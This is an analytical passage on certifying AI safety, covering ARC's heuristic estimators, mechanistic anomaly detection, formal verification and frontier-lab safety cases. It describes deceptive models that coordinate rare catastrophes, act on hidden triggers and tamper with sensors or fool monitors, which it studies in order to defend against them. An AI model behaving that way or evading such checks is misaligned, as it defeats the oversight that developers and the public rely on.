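In ARC's example, a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance of occurring. The presumption of independence gives a catastrophe rate of 10⁻¹⁸, but the true rate is 10⁻⁶ if the conditions always occur together. A service that answers a billion queries a day would then have a thousand catastrophes a day, instead of one in about three million years.

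A deceptive model could do a lot of damage with far less coordination. Suppose the three conditions normally occur by accident and independently, but on one input in a billion the model concludes that it has a good opportunity and makes all three true. Each condition becomes only 0.1% more common, so the estimate barely changes, but the true rate at which all three occur together is a billion times higher.

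| Relationship between the conditions | Frequency of each | Estimate | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Never all true at once | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0 |
| Independent, but all true on one extra input in a billion | 1.001 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.003 × 10⁻¹⁸ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Always together | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻¹⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

Testers would need about a billion runs to see one coordinated case. Detecting the 0.1% increase in any single condition would take more than a trillion runs.

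A model can cause this error without knowing about the estimator. If a plan requires three steps, the model's decision to carry it out causes all three, so they occur together. A heuristic explanation that described this decision would correct the estimate, but someone or something has to find it.

If all we know is how often each condition occurs, the best provable upper bound is one in a million, because a catastrophe can't be more common than any of the conditions it requires. This bound holds however the model coordinates its actions, but it is a trillion times too high if the conditions are independent. To prove a lower rate, we would have to show that the conditions rarely coincide, and ARC considers such proofs unworkable for large networks.

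Even a proof may no longer apply if the inputs change. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. If the model wrongly concludes that it is 2032 on one in a billion of today's inputs, a certified catastrophe rate of one in a billion would be correct today, but the actual rate could be close to 100% in 2032.

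### Building the explanation during training

ARC's reply to these problems is to build the explanation alongside the model, so that whatever training adds to the model also reaches the estimator. It calls this "train and explain". A training algorithm T turns a random seed s, which determines the starting weights and the choice of examples, into final weights T(s). An explaining algorithm E takes the same seed, observes the same training run, and produces advice E(s). ARC conjectures that for every T there is an E with

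$$\mathrm{Time}(E) \le O(\mathrm{Time}(T)),$$

for which a mechanistic estimator G matches sampling on average over seeds and contexts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\Big[\big(G(T(s),E(s),c,\varepsilon)-\mathbb{E}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\,\mathbb{E}_{c,s}\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_{T(s)}(c,x)]\big].$$

The estimator has the same time limit as before. If E takes as long as T, the cost of training doubles. ARC calls this "a small price to pay for avoiding catastrophe". The O notation would also allow E to take ten times as long as T. It would be much harder to persuade a company to pay for that.

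Fixing E before the training run would prevent most cherry-picking, because the developer couldn't choose arguments after seeing how they affect the estimate. This approach would also expose a deceptive model's common cause, provided that E detects the relevant structure when training creates it.

The reply is less complete when training uses the estimate as a target. The conjecture lets us choose E after seeing T, but if T lowers an estimate that depends on E's advice, T also depends on E. We would then need a single E that both supplies the training target and explains the resulting network, and the conjecture doesn't guarantee that one exists.

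ARC's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives a reason to hope that E can keep up with training. If an explanation takes no more bits than the weights, then trying every possible explanation takes no longer than trying every possible set of weights. Real training improves a network step by step, so the argument also has to work for each step. A small change to the weights should require an equally small change to the explanation.

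ARC acknowledges that an explanation can be longer than the thing it explains. The Game of Life, a simulation in which simple rules turn the cells of a grid on and off, takes perhaps 200 bits to describe, but explaining a correlation in it might require describing a pattern of 250 cells. ARC argues that gliders, small patterns that travel across the grid, create large correlations only if they often emerge from random starting grids. A search that uses as much computation as the simulation would therefore find them about as quickly as they emerge. ARC considers it plausible but unproven that, in general, finding an explanation is never harder than finding and running the model.

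### Advice that nobody can verify

The estimator has to accept E's advice without proof. ARC allows this because E can have correct information about a network that it can't prove briefly. Suppose each candidate network gives random-looking yes-or-no answers to 10,000 inputs. A typical candidate answers yes to 50% of them, give or take half a percentage point. If T tries a million candidates and keeps the one with the most yes answers, that network will typically answer yes to about 52.4%. E observed the search, so its advice can include the fact that this network had the most yes answers of a million. The estimator can then raise its estimate above the default of 50% without running the network. But the finished weights don't show that a search took place.

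The estimator could check by running the network on enough inputs, but this takes the extra computation mentioned earlier. Choosing the best of 2ᵏ random candidates multiplies the typical squared deviation from 50% by roughly k, and k can be as large as the number of bits in the weights.

ARC also argues that checking is unnecessary when E has observed the training, because the conjecture guarantees accuracy on average over seeds. An outside party would then need evidence that the developer ran the agreed E on the actual training run and didn't repeat the run until it got a favorable estimate. A proof doesn't require this evidence, because anyone can check it against the weights.

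One possible form of advice, a shorter program that reproduces the weights, would be partly checkable. ARC suspects that any structure that misleads an estimator would also let us compress the weights into such a program. The estimator could confirm that the program reproduces the weights, then treat the program as if it had no further structure. But a program with further structure would pass the same check and could still mislead the estimator. ARC also says it is unclear whether E would have enough time to find the program.

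### Whether the explainer can keep pace

ARC researcher Winer thinks that tracking the training process is necessary to make estimates robust against an adversary. Someone could obfuscate a finished model, as described in the previous section, but an algorithm that had tracked the training could have recorded the model's structure before the obfuscation made it unreadable.

Winer sees a link between watching a network's training and finding a short description of a process that could have produced it. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games without any human data. The rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed together determine its weights, but recovering the weights from that description requires repeating the training run. Winer suggests that the advice might consist of this short program followed by a series of longer programs that take less time to run.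 He describes many of the ideas in this part of the agenda as half-baked.

If E falls behind and misses some structure, sampling will not correct the estimate, because a mechanistic estimator can't assume that untested inputs resemble the ones it has run. For example, if a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for a network's average output, ARC wants the estimate to stay close to 0 even after the network outputs 1 on all 100 inputs that the estimator tries.

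Matching the accuracy of sampling is also a weak standard for rare events. If ARC's three conditions always occur together, C's output has a variance of about 10⁻⁶, so a sample of N runs has an expected squared error of about 10⁻⁶/N. An estimate of 10⁻¹⁸ misses the coordination completely, but its squared error is only about 10⁻¹², so it meets the standard for any N up to a million. Protection against a deceptive model therefore depends on ARC's further hope of doing much better than sampling on trained networks.

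Nobody has yet shown a nontrivial case in which E works. For the networks with one very wide hidden layer described earlier, ARC believes that E could learn the advice alongside gradient descent, but how to turn that advice into an estimate was still unsolved in 2025. Winer says that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag".

Matolcsi, the former ARC researcher, points out that language models usually begin training by learning to predict text. At that stage, nobody knows which later behavior will need explaining. He finds the task daunting because E would have to explain why the model predicts text well, in enough generality that a little more work could turn the result into an explanation of any dangerous behavior.

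In an exchange about Matolcsi's objections, a defender of the plan argued that the search for explanations could copy gradient descent, which somehow leads a model to memorize some facts and derive others. A search that sorted facts the same way would accept "Obama follows Barack" as a basic fact, but not "this model acts deceptively", because deception results from the model's own computation. Matolcsi replied that gradient descent finds good predictors without excluding deceptive ones. He said E has a harder task, because it must reliably find deception even when this doesn't help explain the model's performance, yet ignore other details that don't affect performance. He saw no way to write an objective that would make E do both.

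### Checking whether the reason is the usual one

Even a perfect estimate of how often C fires doesn't help if the model can fool C. ARC hopes to solve this with *mechanistic anomaly detection*, a method for flagging outputs that look good for an unusual reason.

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates the idea with a model that predicts what cameras in a vault will show. In a set of trusted cases, the cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. Researchers would find a heuristic explanation for the model's predictions in those cases, then check whether it still applies to each new prediction. If a thief replaces the diamond with a fake, the pictures look the same but the explanation no longer applies.

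ARC hopes this would also catch a deceptive model. During training, such a model answers honestly, so its answers depend on what it believes about the world, but once it turns against its users they depend on what helps its plan. If a detector flagged this change, developers could shut the model down and retrain it on the flagged case, provided the shutdown came in time and wasn't itself a catastrophe.

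An explanation will usually contain several reasons, none labeled as good or bad. ARC proposes choosing a number ε larger than the share of trusted cases that might have a bad reason. Any set of reasons that covers at least 1 − ε of the trusted cases could be the full set of good ones, so an output passes only if every such set accounts for it.

Suppose that in 95% of trusted cases the diamond appears safe because nobody tried to steal it, in 4.99% because a guard stopped the thief, and in 0.01% because someone tampered with the cameras. Let ε be 0.1%. Without tampering, the other reasons cover 99.99% of cases, which is above the 99.9% threshold, so the rule flags tampering. Without the stopped thefts, the other reasons cover only 95.01%, so the rule doesn't flag stopped thefts. But if the guard had stopped thieves in only 0.05% of trusted cases, the other reasons would cover 99.95%, and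 the rule would flag these successful defenses too.

ARC suggested reducing these false alarms by using two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. After a successful defense, both sensors give normal readings because the diamond is still there. A thief who takes the diamond has to deceive each sensor to keep both readings normal, so the readings then agree for a different reason.

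Matolcsi expects many false alarms anyway, perhaps whenever a thief uses an unfamiliar drill. He also doubts that "the usual reason" can separate a deceptive model's good behavior from its bad behavior. If "reason" is defined broadly, the model always has the same one, which is to do whatever will help it gain power, but a narrow definition will make the detector keep flagging harmless new situations. The model might also have done small amounts of unnoticed harm during training, which would then be part of the usual explanation.

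Matolcsi discusses another of ARC's ideas, which relies on tampering being fragile. If we remove half of the steps in a plan to tamper with the cameras, one camera might show the diamond while another shows an empty vault. Removing half of an honest guard's actions might let the thief succeed, but the cameras would still agree. Matolcsi finds this clever but points out that a thief might also tamper with the cameras. If an honest guard then protected only half of the cameras, they would disagree in the same way. The test might also miss an AI that hired people to do the tampering. ARC recommends his posts to readers who want to understand objections to its plans.

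*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes tests of many detectors that use models' internal features to flag unusual cases. Some were very accurate on particular tasks, but none worked well across all the models and tasks. These detectors do not use heuristic explanations, so the results are not a direct test of ARC's proposal.

In its 2025 plan, ARC would use the anomaly detector in training. Let A(x) be 1 if C reports no catastrophe on input x for an unusual reason, and 0 otherwise. The model would then learn to minimize

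$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\big[\max\{C(M(x)),\,A(x)\}\big].$$

This penalizes both detected catastrophes and suspicious successes. It also makes the anomaly detector a training target, so training could find outputs that fool both A and C.

### When different reasons look the same

Anomaly detection also requires an efficient way to tell one reason from another. In ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?*, Christiano asks whether one always exists. The hardest example he found comes from testing whether a number n is prime. The Fermat test picks a random whole number a, calculates the remainder when aⁿ is divided by n, and passes n if the remainder is a. Every prime passes for every a, and so do a few other numbers, called Carmichael numbers, for a completely different reason.

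The smallest Carmichael number, 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, passes the Fermat test because 2, 10 and 16, which are each one less than a prime factor, all happen to divide 560. Someone who defined "prime" as "passes the Fermat test" and then searched for a prime with some unusual property might get a Carmichael number. Similarly, an AI that searched for actions after which cameras show happy people might find one that tampers with the cameras.

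Better tests for primes exist. Dividing 2²⁸⁰ by 561 leaves a remainder of 1, and dividing 2¹⁴⁰ by 561 leaves 67. So 67² also leaves a remainder of 1. If 561 were prime, only numbers that leave a remainder of 1 or 560 could have a square that does this, so the test efficiently shows that 561 is not prime. However, Christiano sees no obvious way to get from the Fermat test to a better one automatically, and mathematicians didn't find such tests until the 1970s. Gradient descent might learn something like the Fermat test without learning how to distinguish the two reasons for passing it.

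In every case Christiano knew of where two clearly different mechanisms produce the same behavior, a known efficient method can distinguish them. He still put the chance at only about 20% that some formal version of the claim "different mechanisms are always distinguishable" is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. If the claim is false, other kinds of interpretability have the same problem. The model might not represent the difference between a safe person and a convincing picture of one, so there would be no hidden knowledge to extract. A proof about what the cameras show would not help either, because it would hold in both cases.

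As an alternative, he considers making sensors so robust that tampering with them is harder than doing the intended task. He dislikes relying on this because the most capable AI systems might then, in some sense, want to tamper, with only the defenders' physical advantage stopping them.

In 2026, Winer listed mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) as an optional part of ARC's plan and wrote that he "can't even begin to articulate how MAD would work". Many of his colleagues remain optimistic about it, but ARC has mostly postponed work on it while studying why models perform well in training.

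## What each kind of certificate can support in a safety case

The decision to use a system depends on many claims, and a certificate covers only one of them. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power set out the whole argument in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The writer breaks the overall claim into smaller claims until there is evidence for each. Proofs, heuristic estimates and tests suit different parts of the argument.

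Suppose a company wants its employees to use a coding agent inside a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agent away from outside systems. The agent can damage an outside system only if it attempts something harmful (A), a monitor misses the attempt (M) and the sandbox fails to contain it (S). So

$$\Pr[\text{damage}] \le \Pr[A]\cdot\Pr[M \mid A]\cdot\Pr[S \mid A \text{ and } M].$$

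This does not assume independence, but the last two factors are conditional, since they describe how the monitor and the sandbox perform when the agent is misbehaving.

A proof could support the last factor. If engineers prove that the sandbox software never opens an outside connection, whatever the agent does, the proof holds even if the agent misbehaves. It doesn't cover faulty hardware or an employee who misconfigures the network.

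Testers can measure the middle factor by planting harmful actions and counting how many the monitor misses. But a miss rate of m over all the planted actions only guarantees a miss rate of at most m/q on a subset that makes up a fraction q of them. If the monitor misses 1% overall, and 1% of the planted actions resemble what a real agent would try, it could miss all of those.

ARC's estimators are meant for the first factor, how often the agent attempts harm, but none works on a trained language model yet. For now, a developer can measure this factor by testing, though the results are weak evidence if the agent behaves differently in tests. The developer can instead assume that the factor equals 1 and rely entirely on the monitor and the sandbox.

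### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want the whole safety case to end in a quantitative guarantee. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes building AI systems around three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces an auditable certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

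Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Conclusions drawn from even a long clean record depend on assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention probably fails less than once per million miles. That is slightly generous, since the rule of three only bounds the rate at about three failures per million miles. They also note that the inference could stop holding if human drivers became more aggressive around self-driving cars.

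They use civil engineering as their example of what theory can achieve. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. This example supports deducing how a structure behaves, but structural engineers mostly deduce estimates and add a safety margin, so it supports ARC's approach about as well as it supports proof.

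The program is also broader than its name suggests. A guarantee can be a proof or a sound upper bound on the probability of harm. Where neither is available, Dalrymple and colleagues accept an estimate of an upper bound, provided the estimate converges as the verifier uses more computation. This standard, which sampling also meets, is much weaker, because knowing that an estimate converges isn't enough to determine how far off it is after a given amount of computation.

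Later work has mostly aimed at smaller guarantees or better world models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that guarantees can apply to only some modules of a system, which leaves fewer modules for people to control actively. One way to get such modules is to turn part of what a network has learned into ordinary verified code. This won't work for everything the network has learned, just as a physicist could write a program for steering a rocket but not for recognizing their own mother.

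In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark, a physicist who coauthored the 2024 paper, describes a toy case in which his group automatically extracted the algorithm a network had learned for adding numbers, rewrote it in a language designed for verification, and proved that it adds all numbers correctly. He argues that selling artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, as it is for drugs. The comparison is a little awkward for advocates of proof, because the bounds for drugs come from trials on a sample of patients.

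The world model is harder. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model of their environment while building a simpler symbolic version that a verifier can analyze. The agent would keep checking for deviations from its specification and correct them. This is a research vision supported by results on parts of the problem. In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through the agent's observations, its memory, or how it evaluates and carries out plans, and they can persist when the model updates.

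### Dickson's objections

Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) starts by noting that proofs are about symbols, while the harms that worry people happen in the physical world. His main example is the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars. Its engineers used a formal tool to guarantee that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but nobody proved that the lander would land safely. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk to software. On those figures, eliminating every software failure would lower a 50% risk to about 40%.

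He thinks most serious threats are too complicated to model. Proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require simulating its effects on a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells, over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, very simple cell. The simulation would also need data on the body's initial state. When researchers at Google mapped a millionth of a human brain, they produced 1,400 terabytes of data, so a whole brain would take about 1.4 billion terabytes.

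A critical reply to Dickson objects that the advocates proposed something narrower. They suggested proving that a DNA synthesizer cannot make certain pathogens, which requires a model of the machine but not of the human body. The correction is fair, though the narrower claim leaves out dangerous sequences that nobody thought to list. Advocates can also answer that engineers can design systems that are easy to verify instead of verifying whatever they are given. That works for locks, sandboxes and simple controllers, but it doesn't help much with an already trained language model.

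Dickson expects AI to help more with finding proofs than with modeling the world, which is the harder part. Progress on verifiers fits this so far. For example, an AI tool wrote most of the verifier Vibecheck, but people still had to supply each property for Vibecheck to prove.

Dickson's last objection is that a proof may not match the machine in use. Someone who checks a proof about a DNA synthesizer still doesn't know whether the synthesizer on the bench matches the one in the proof or has hidden changes or manufacturing defects. A chatbot's users have even less evidence of a match, because they never see the weights. Heuristic estimates have the same problem. Dickson concludes that certificates would require continuous inspection, with access that AI companies are unlikely to grant.

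Part of this dispute is about the word "guarantee". Dickson thinks most advocates are promising a failure rate of zero, and says rough estimates of the rate would be a much more reasonable aim, though less valuable. Dalrymple and colleagues explicitly allow such estimates. They disagree more deeply about whether anyone can build a world model good enough for the result to matter.

### Whether either will be ready in time

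ARC expects heuristic explanations to scale where proofs cannot, because a heuristic explanation can presume that structure is absent without proving it. This removes one obstacle to certifying a neural network, but not the ones Dickson emphasizes. The definition of catastrophe or the description of the inputs can still be wrong if it rests on a poor model of the world.

Both approaches may be worthwhile, but it's possible that neither will be ready when developers need it. Dickson expects major AI assistance with world models to come only from superintelligence, which would be too late. ARC researcher Winer writes that it will be years before the group can test ways of specifying what a model should be aligned to. Developers make decisions much faster. OpenAI canceled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after it began releasing GPT-6 Astra (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.1 Pulled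 As Insufficiently Aligned*).

Some critics of formal verification make this argument for using several methods at once. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, says that he likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of approaches, but that many papers claim too much for it.

### What developers rely on in 2026

In 2024, Anthropic sketched safety cases for a hypothetical model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and to undermine the tests meant to detect these abilities. By late 2026, OpenAI had begun to use safety cases for real decisions. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that matching the rigor of aviation safety cases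 is hard. The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning but not deployment.

OpenAI's training safety guidelines rely on tests, containment, monitoring and human review. According to Bu's Chinese news report *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from a different team must write a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety case and independently assesses the risk. The reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. If a new finding, such as a security hole, might invalidate the safety case, OpenAI is supposed to pause all the affected runs. None of the measures described by Bu, Mowshowitz or The Indian Express involves a proof about a network or an estimate deduced from its weights. Mowshowitz thinks fully implementing the guidelines would be a large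 improvement but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that existing evaluations had missed and that appeared when employees used a model built for long tasks. The company paused access, built new evaluations from the failures, and restored limited access. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* explains that in August the company kept its largest planned training run on hold while it used smaller runs to gather evidence of alignment.

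OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of protection, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. Frontier training takes place without live internet access, and teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to break out of the sandboxes. How much protection the layers add depends on how their failures are related. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss fault trees, a standard engineering method in which, if two components fail independently and each fails at most once in n uses, they fail together at most once in n² uses. As with ARC's three conditions for a catastrophe, the real rate of joint failure could be far higher if one trick defeats every layer. A developer who multiplies the failure rates without checking that the layers fail independently is making a heuristic estimate.

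In November, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside assessors, giving them some of the access that Dickson doubted companies would grant, including model checkpoints and source code. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* lists four claims that one assessor, Apollo Research, will examine: training did not reward subversion, strong tests do not elicit it, models have not attempted it during internal use, and monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. The third claim depends on the fourth, because a clean record is weak evidence if the monitors would have missed an attempt. Another assessor, Goodfire, will analyze models during training runs, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire's work on models' internals is the closest of the four to what ARC has in mind, but its stated purpose is debugging and alignment, and it is not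 expected to produce a failure rate.

### Six questions for a judge

Someone who has to decide how much weight a certificate deserves can ask the same questions about a proof, an estimate or a test.

1. What exactly does the certificate claim? The judge should be able to write down the quantity, the threshold and the definition of failure. It is a bad sign if the certificate is about a network's label or command and the safety case treats it as a claim about what happens in the world.
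2. Over which inputs? There should be a way to tell whether any given input is covered. "Normal use" is too vague, and a description that leaves out what the model's tools return is incomplete.
3. Which assumptions are defaults? Each should have a proof or a measurement behind it, or a label saying that it has neither. Watch for failure rates that someone has multiplied together without any evidence that the failures are independent.
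4. Who looked for considerations on the other side, and how hard? A search is worth little if only the developer carried it out, or if it ended as soon as the number looked good enough.
5. Did anyone optimize the model against this check? If the developer trained the model to pass the check, or chose it from many candidates because it passed, and has no fresh check to offer, the result may be far too favorable. A sound proof is the exception.
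6. What happens if the certificate is later overturned? Someone should have the authority and the means to withdraw the system. If the first sign of an error would be an irreversible disaster, the certificate needs to be much stronger.

### A braking controller

Consider an imaginary warehouse cart with a small neural network as its controller. The network reads the distance d to the nearest obstacle, up to 20 meters, and the cart's speed v, up to 3 meters per second. A verifier has proved that the network commands full braking whenever

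$$d \le \frac{v^2}{4} + 1.$$

A cart that slows by 2 meters per second every second needs v²/4 meters to stop, so this leaves a meter to spare.

The claim is precise, but it is about the braking command, not collisions. It covers every distance and speed in the stated range, so nobody has to describe typical use. The proof contains no defaults, but the safety case adds two, that the brakes work as well as assumed and that the obstacle stays still. On a wet floor, the cart might slow by only 1 meter per second every second. At top speed it would begin braking 3.25 meters from the obstacle, need 4.5 meters to stop, and hit the obstacle at about 1.6 meters per second.

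So the search for counter-considerations should focus on the warehouse. A second verifier can recheck the network, but identifying hazards such as wet floors takes someone who knows the building. The developer can test the brakes under realistic conditions. If 299 independent stops produce no failure, the rate of bad stops is below 1% with 95% confidence. However good the proof is, the combined argument then supports only an upper bound of about 1% on the failure rate.

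Training the network to pass the verifier does no harm here. The certificate could be overturned because the verifier had a bug or the floor was more slippery than expected. If so, the owner can take the carts out of service the same day, and a bumper that cuts the power would limit the damage in the meantime. The proof can support the claim that the network brakes in time, and tests can support most of the rest of the safety case.

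### A catastrophe rate for a language model

Suppose that ARC's methods eventually work on large language models, and a developer uses them to estimate that its model will cause a catastrophe on one query in a trillion. At a billion queries a day, there would be about one catastrophe every 1,000 days, which might already be unacceptable.

The judge would have trouble with the first two questions, because the number depends on a catastrophe detector that may miss some catastrophes and on a description of what people will ask next year. The third question would be harder still, because every relationship between neurons that the explanation leaves out is a default, and there are far too many to list. An outside judge also can't tell when the search for missing structure has gone far enough without knowing how much optimization went into the model. Under ARC's plan, the developer would train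 the model against the estimate, so the answer to the fifth question would be yes.

Suppose the judge is nevertheless 99% sure that the estimate is right, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it missed something that raises the rate to one in a million. The overall probability of a catastrophe per query is then

$$0.99\times10^{-12} + 0.01\times10^{-6} \approx 10^{-8},$$

which is ten thousand times the estimate. Almost all of it comes from the possibility that the estimate is wrong. To bring that part down to one in a trillion, the judge would have to be about 99.9999% sure that nothing important was missing, and nobody knows how to justify that much confidence in a heuristic explanation.

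Proofs have a milder version of this problem. Even the best verifiers occasionally give wrong answers, so a judge shouldn't treat the result of a single run as certain to one part in a trillion either. The problem is milder because a separate program can check a proof, while no comparable check exists for whether an explanation left something out.

The sixth question matters most in this case. The cart's owner can learn from a collision at walking pace, but the developer might not learn that the estimate was wrong until the catastrophe happened. A low estimate therefore wouldn't justify removing the monitor or the sandbox. Even a rough high estimate would be useful, because the developer could hold the model back and look for the inputs responsible, and a false alarm would only cause a delay.
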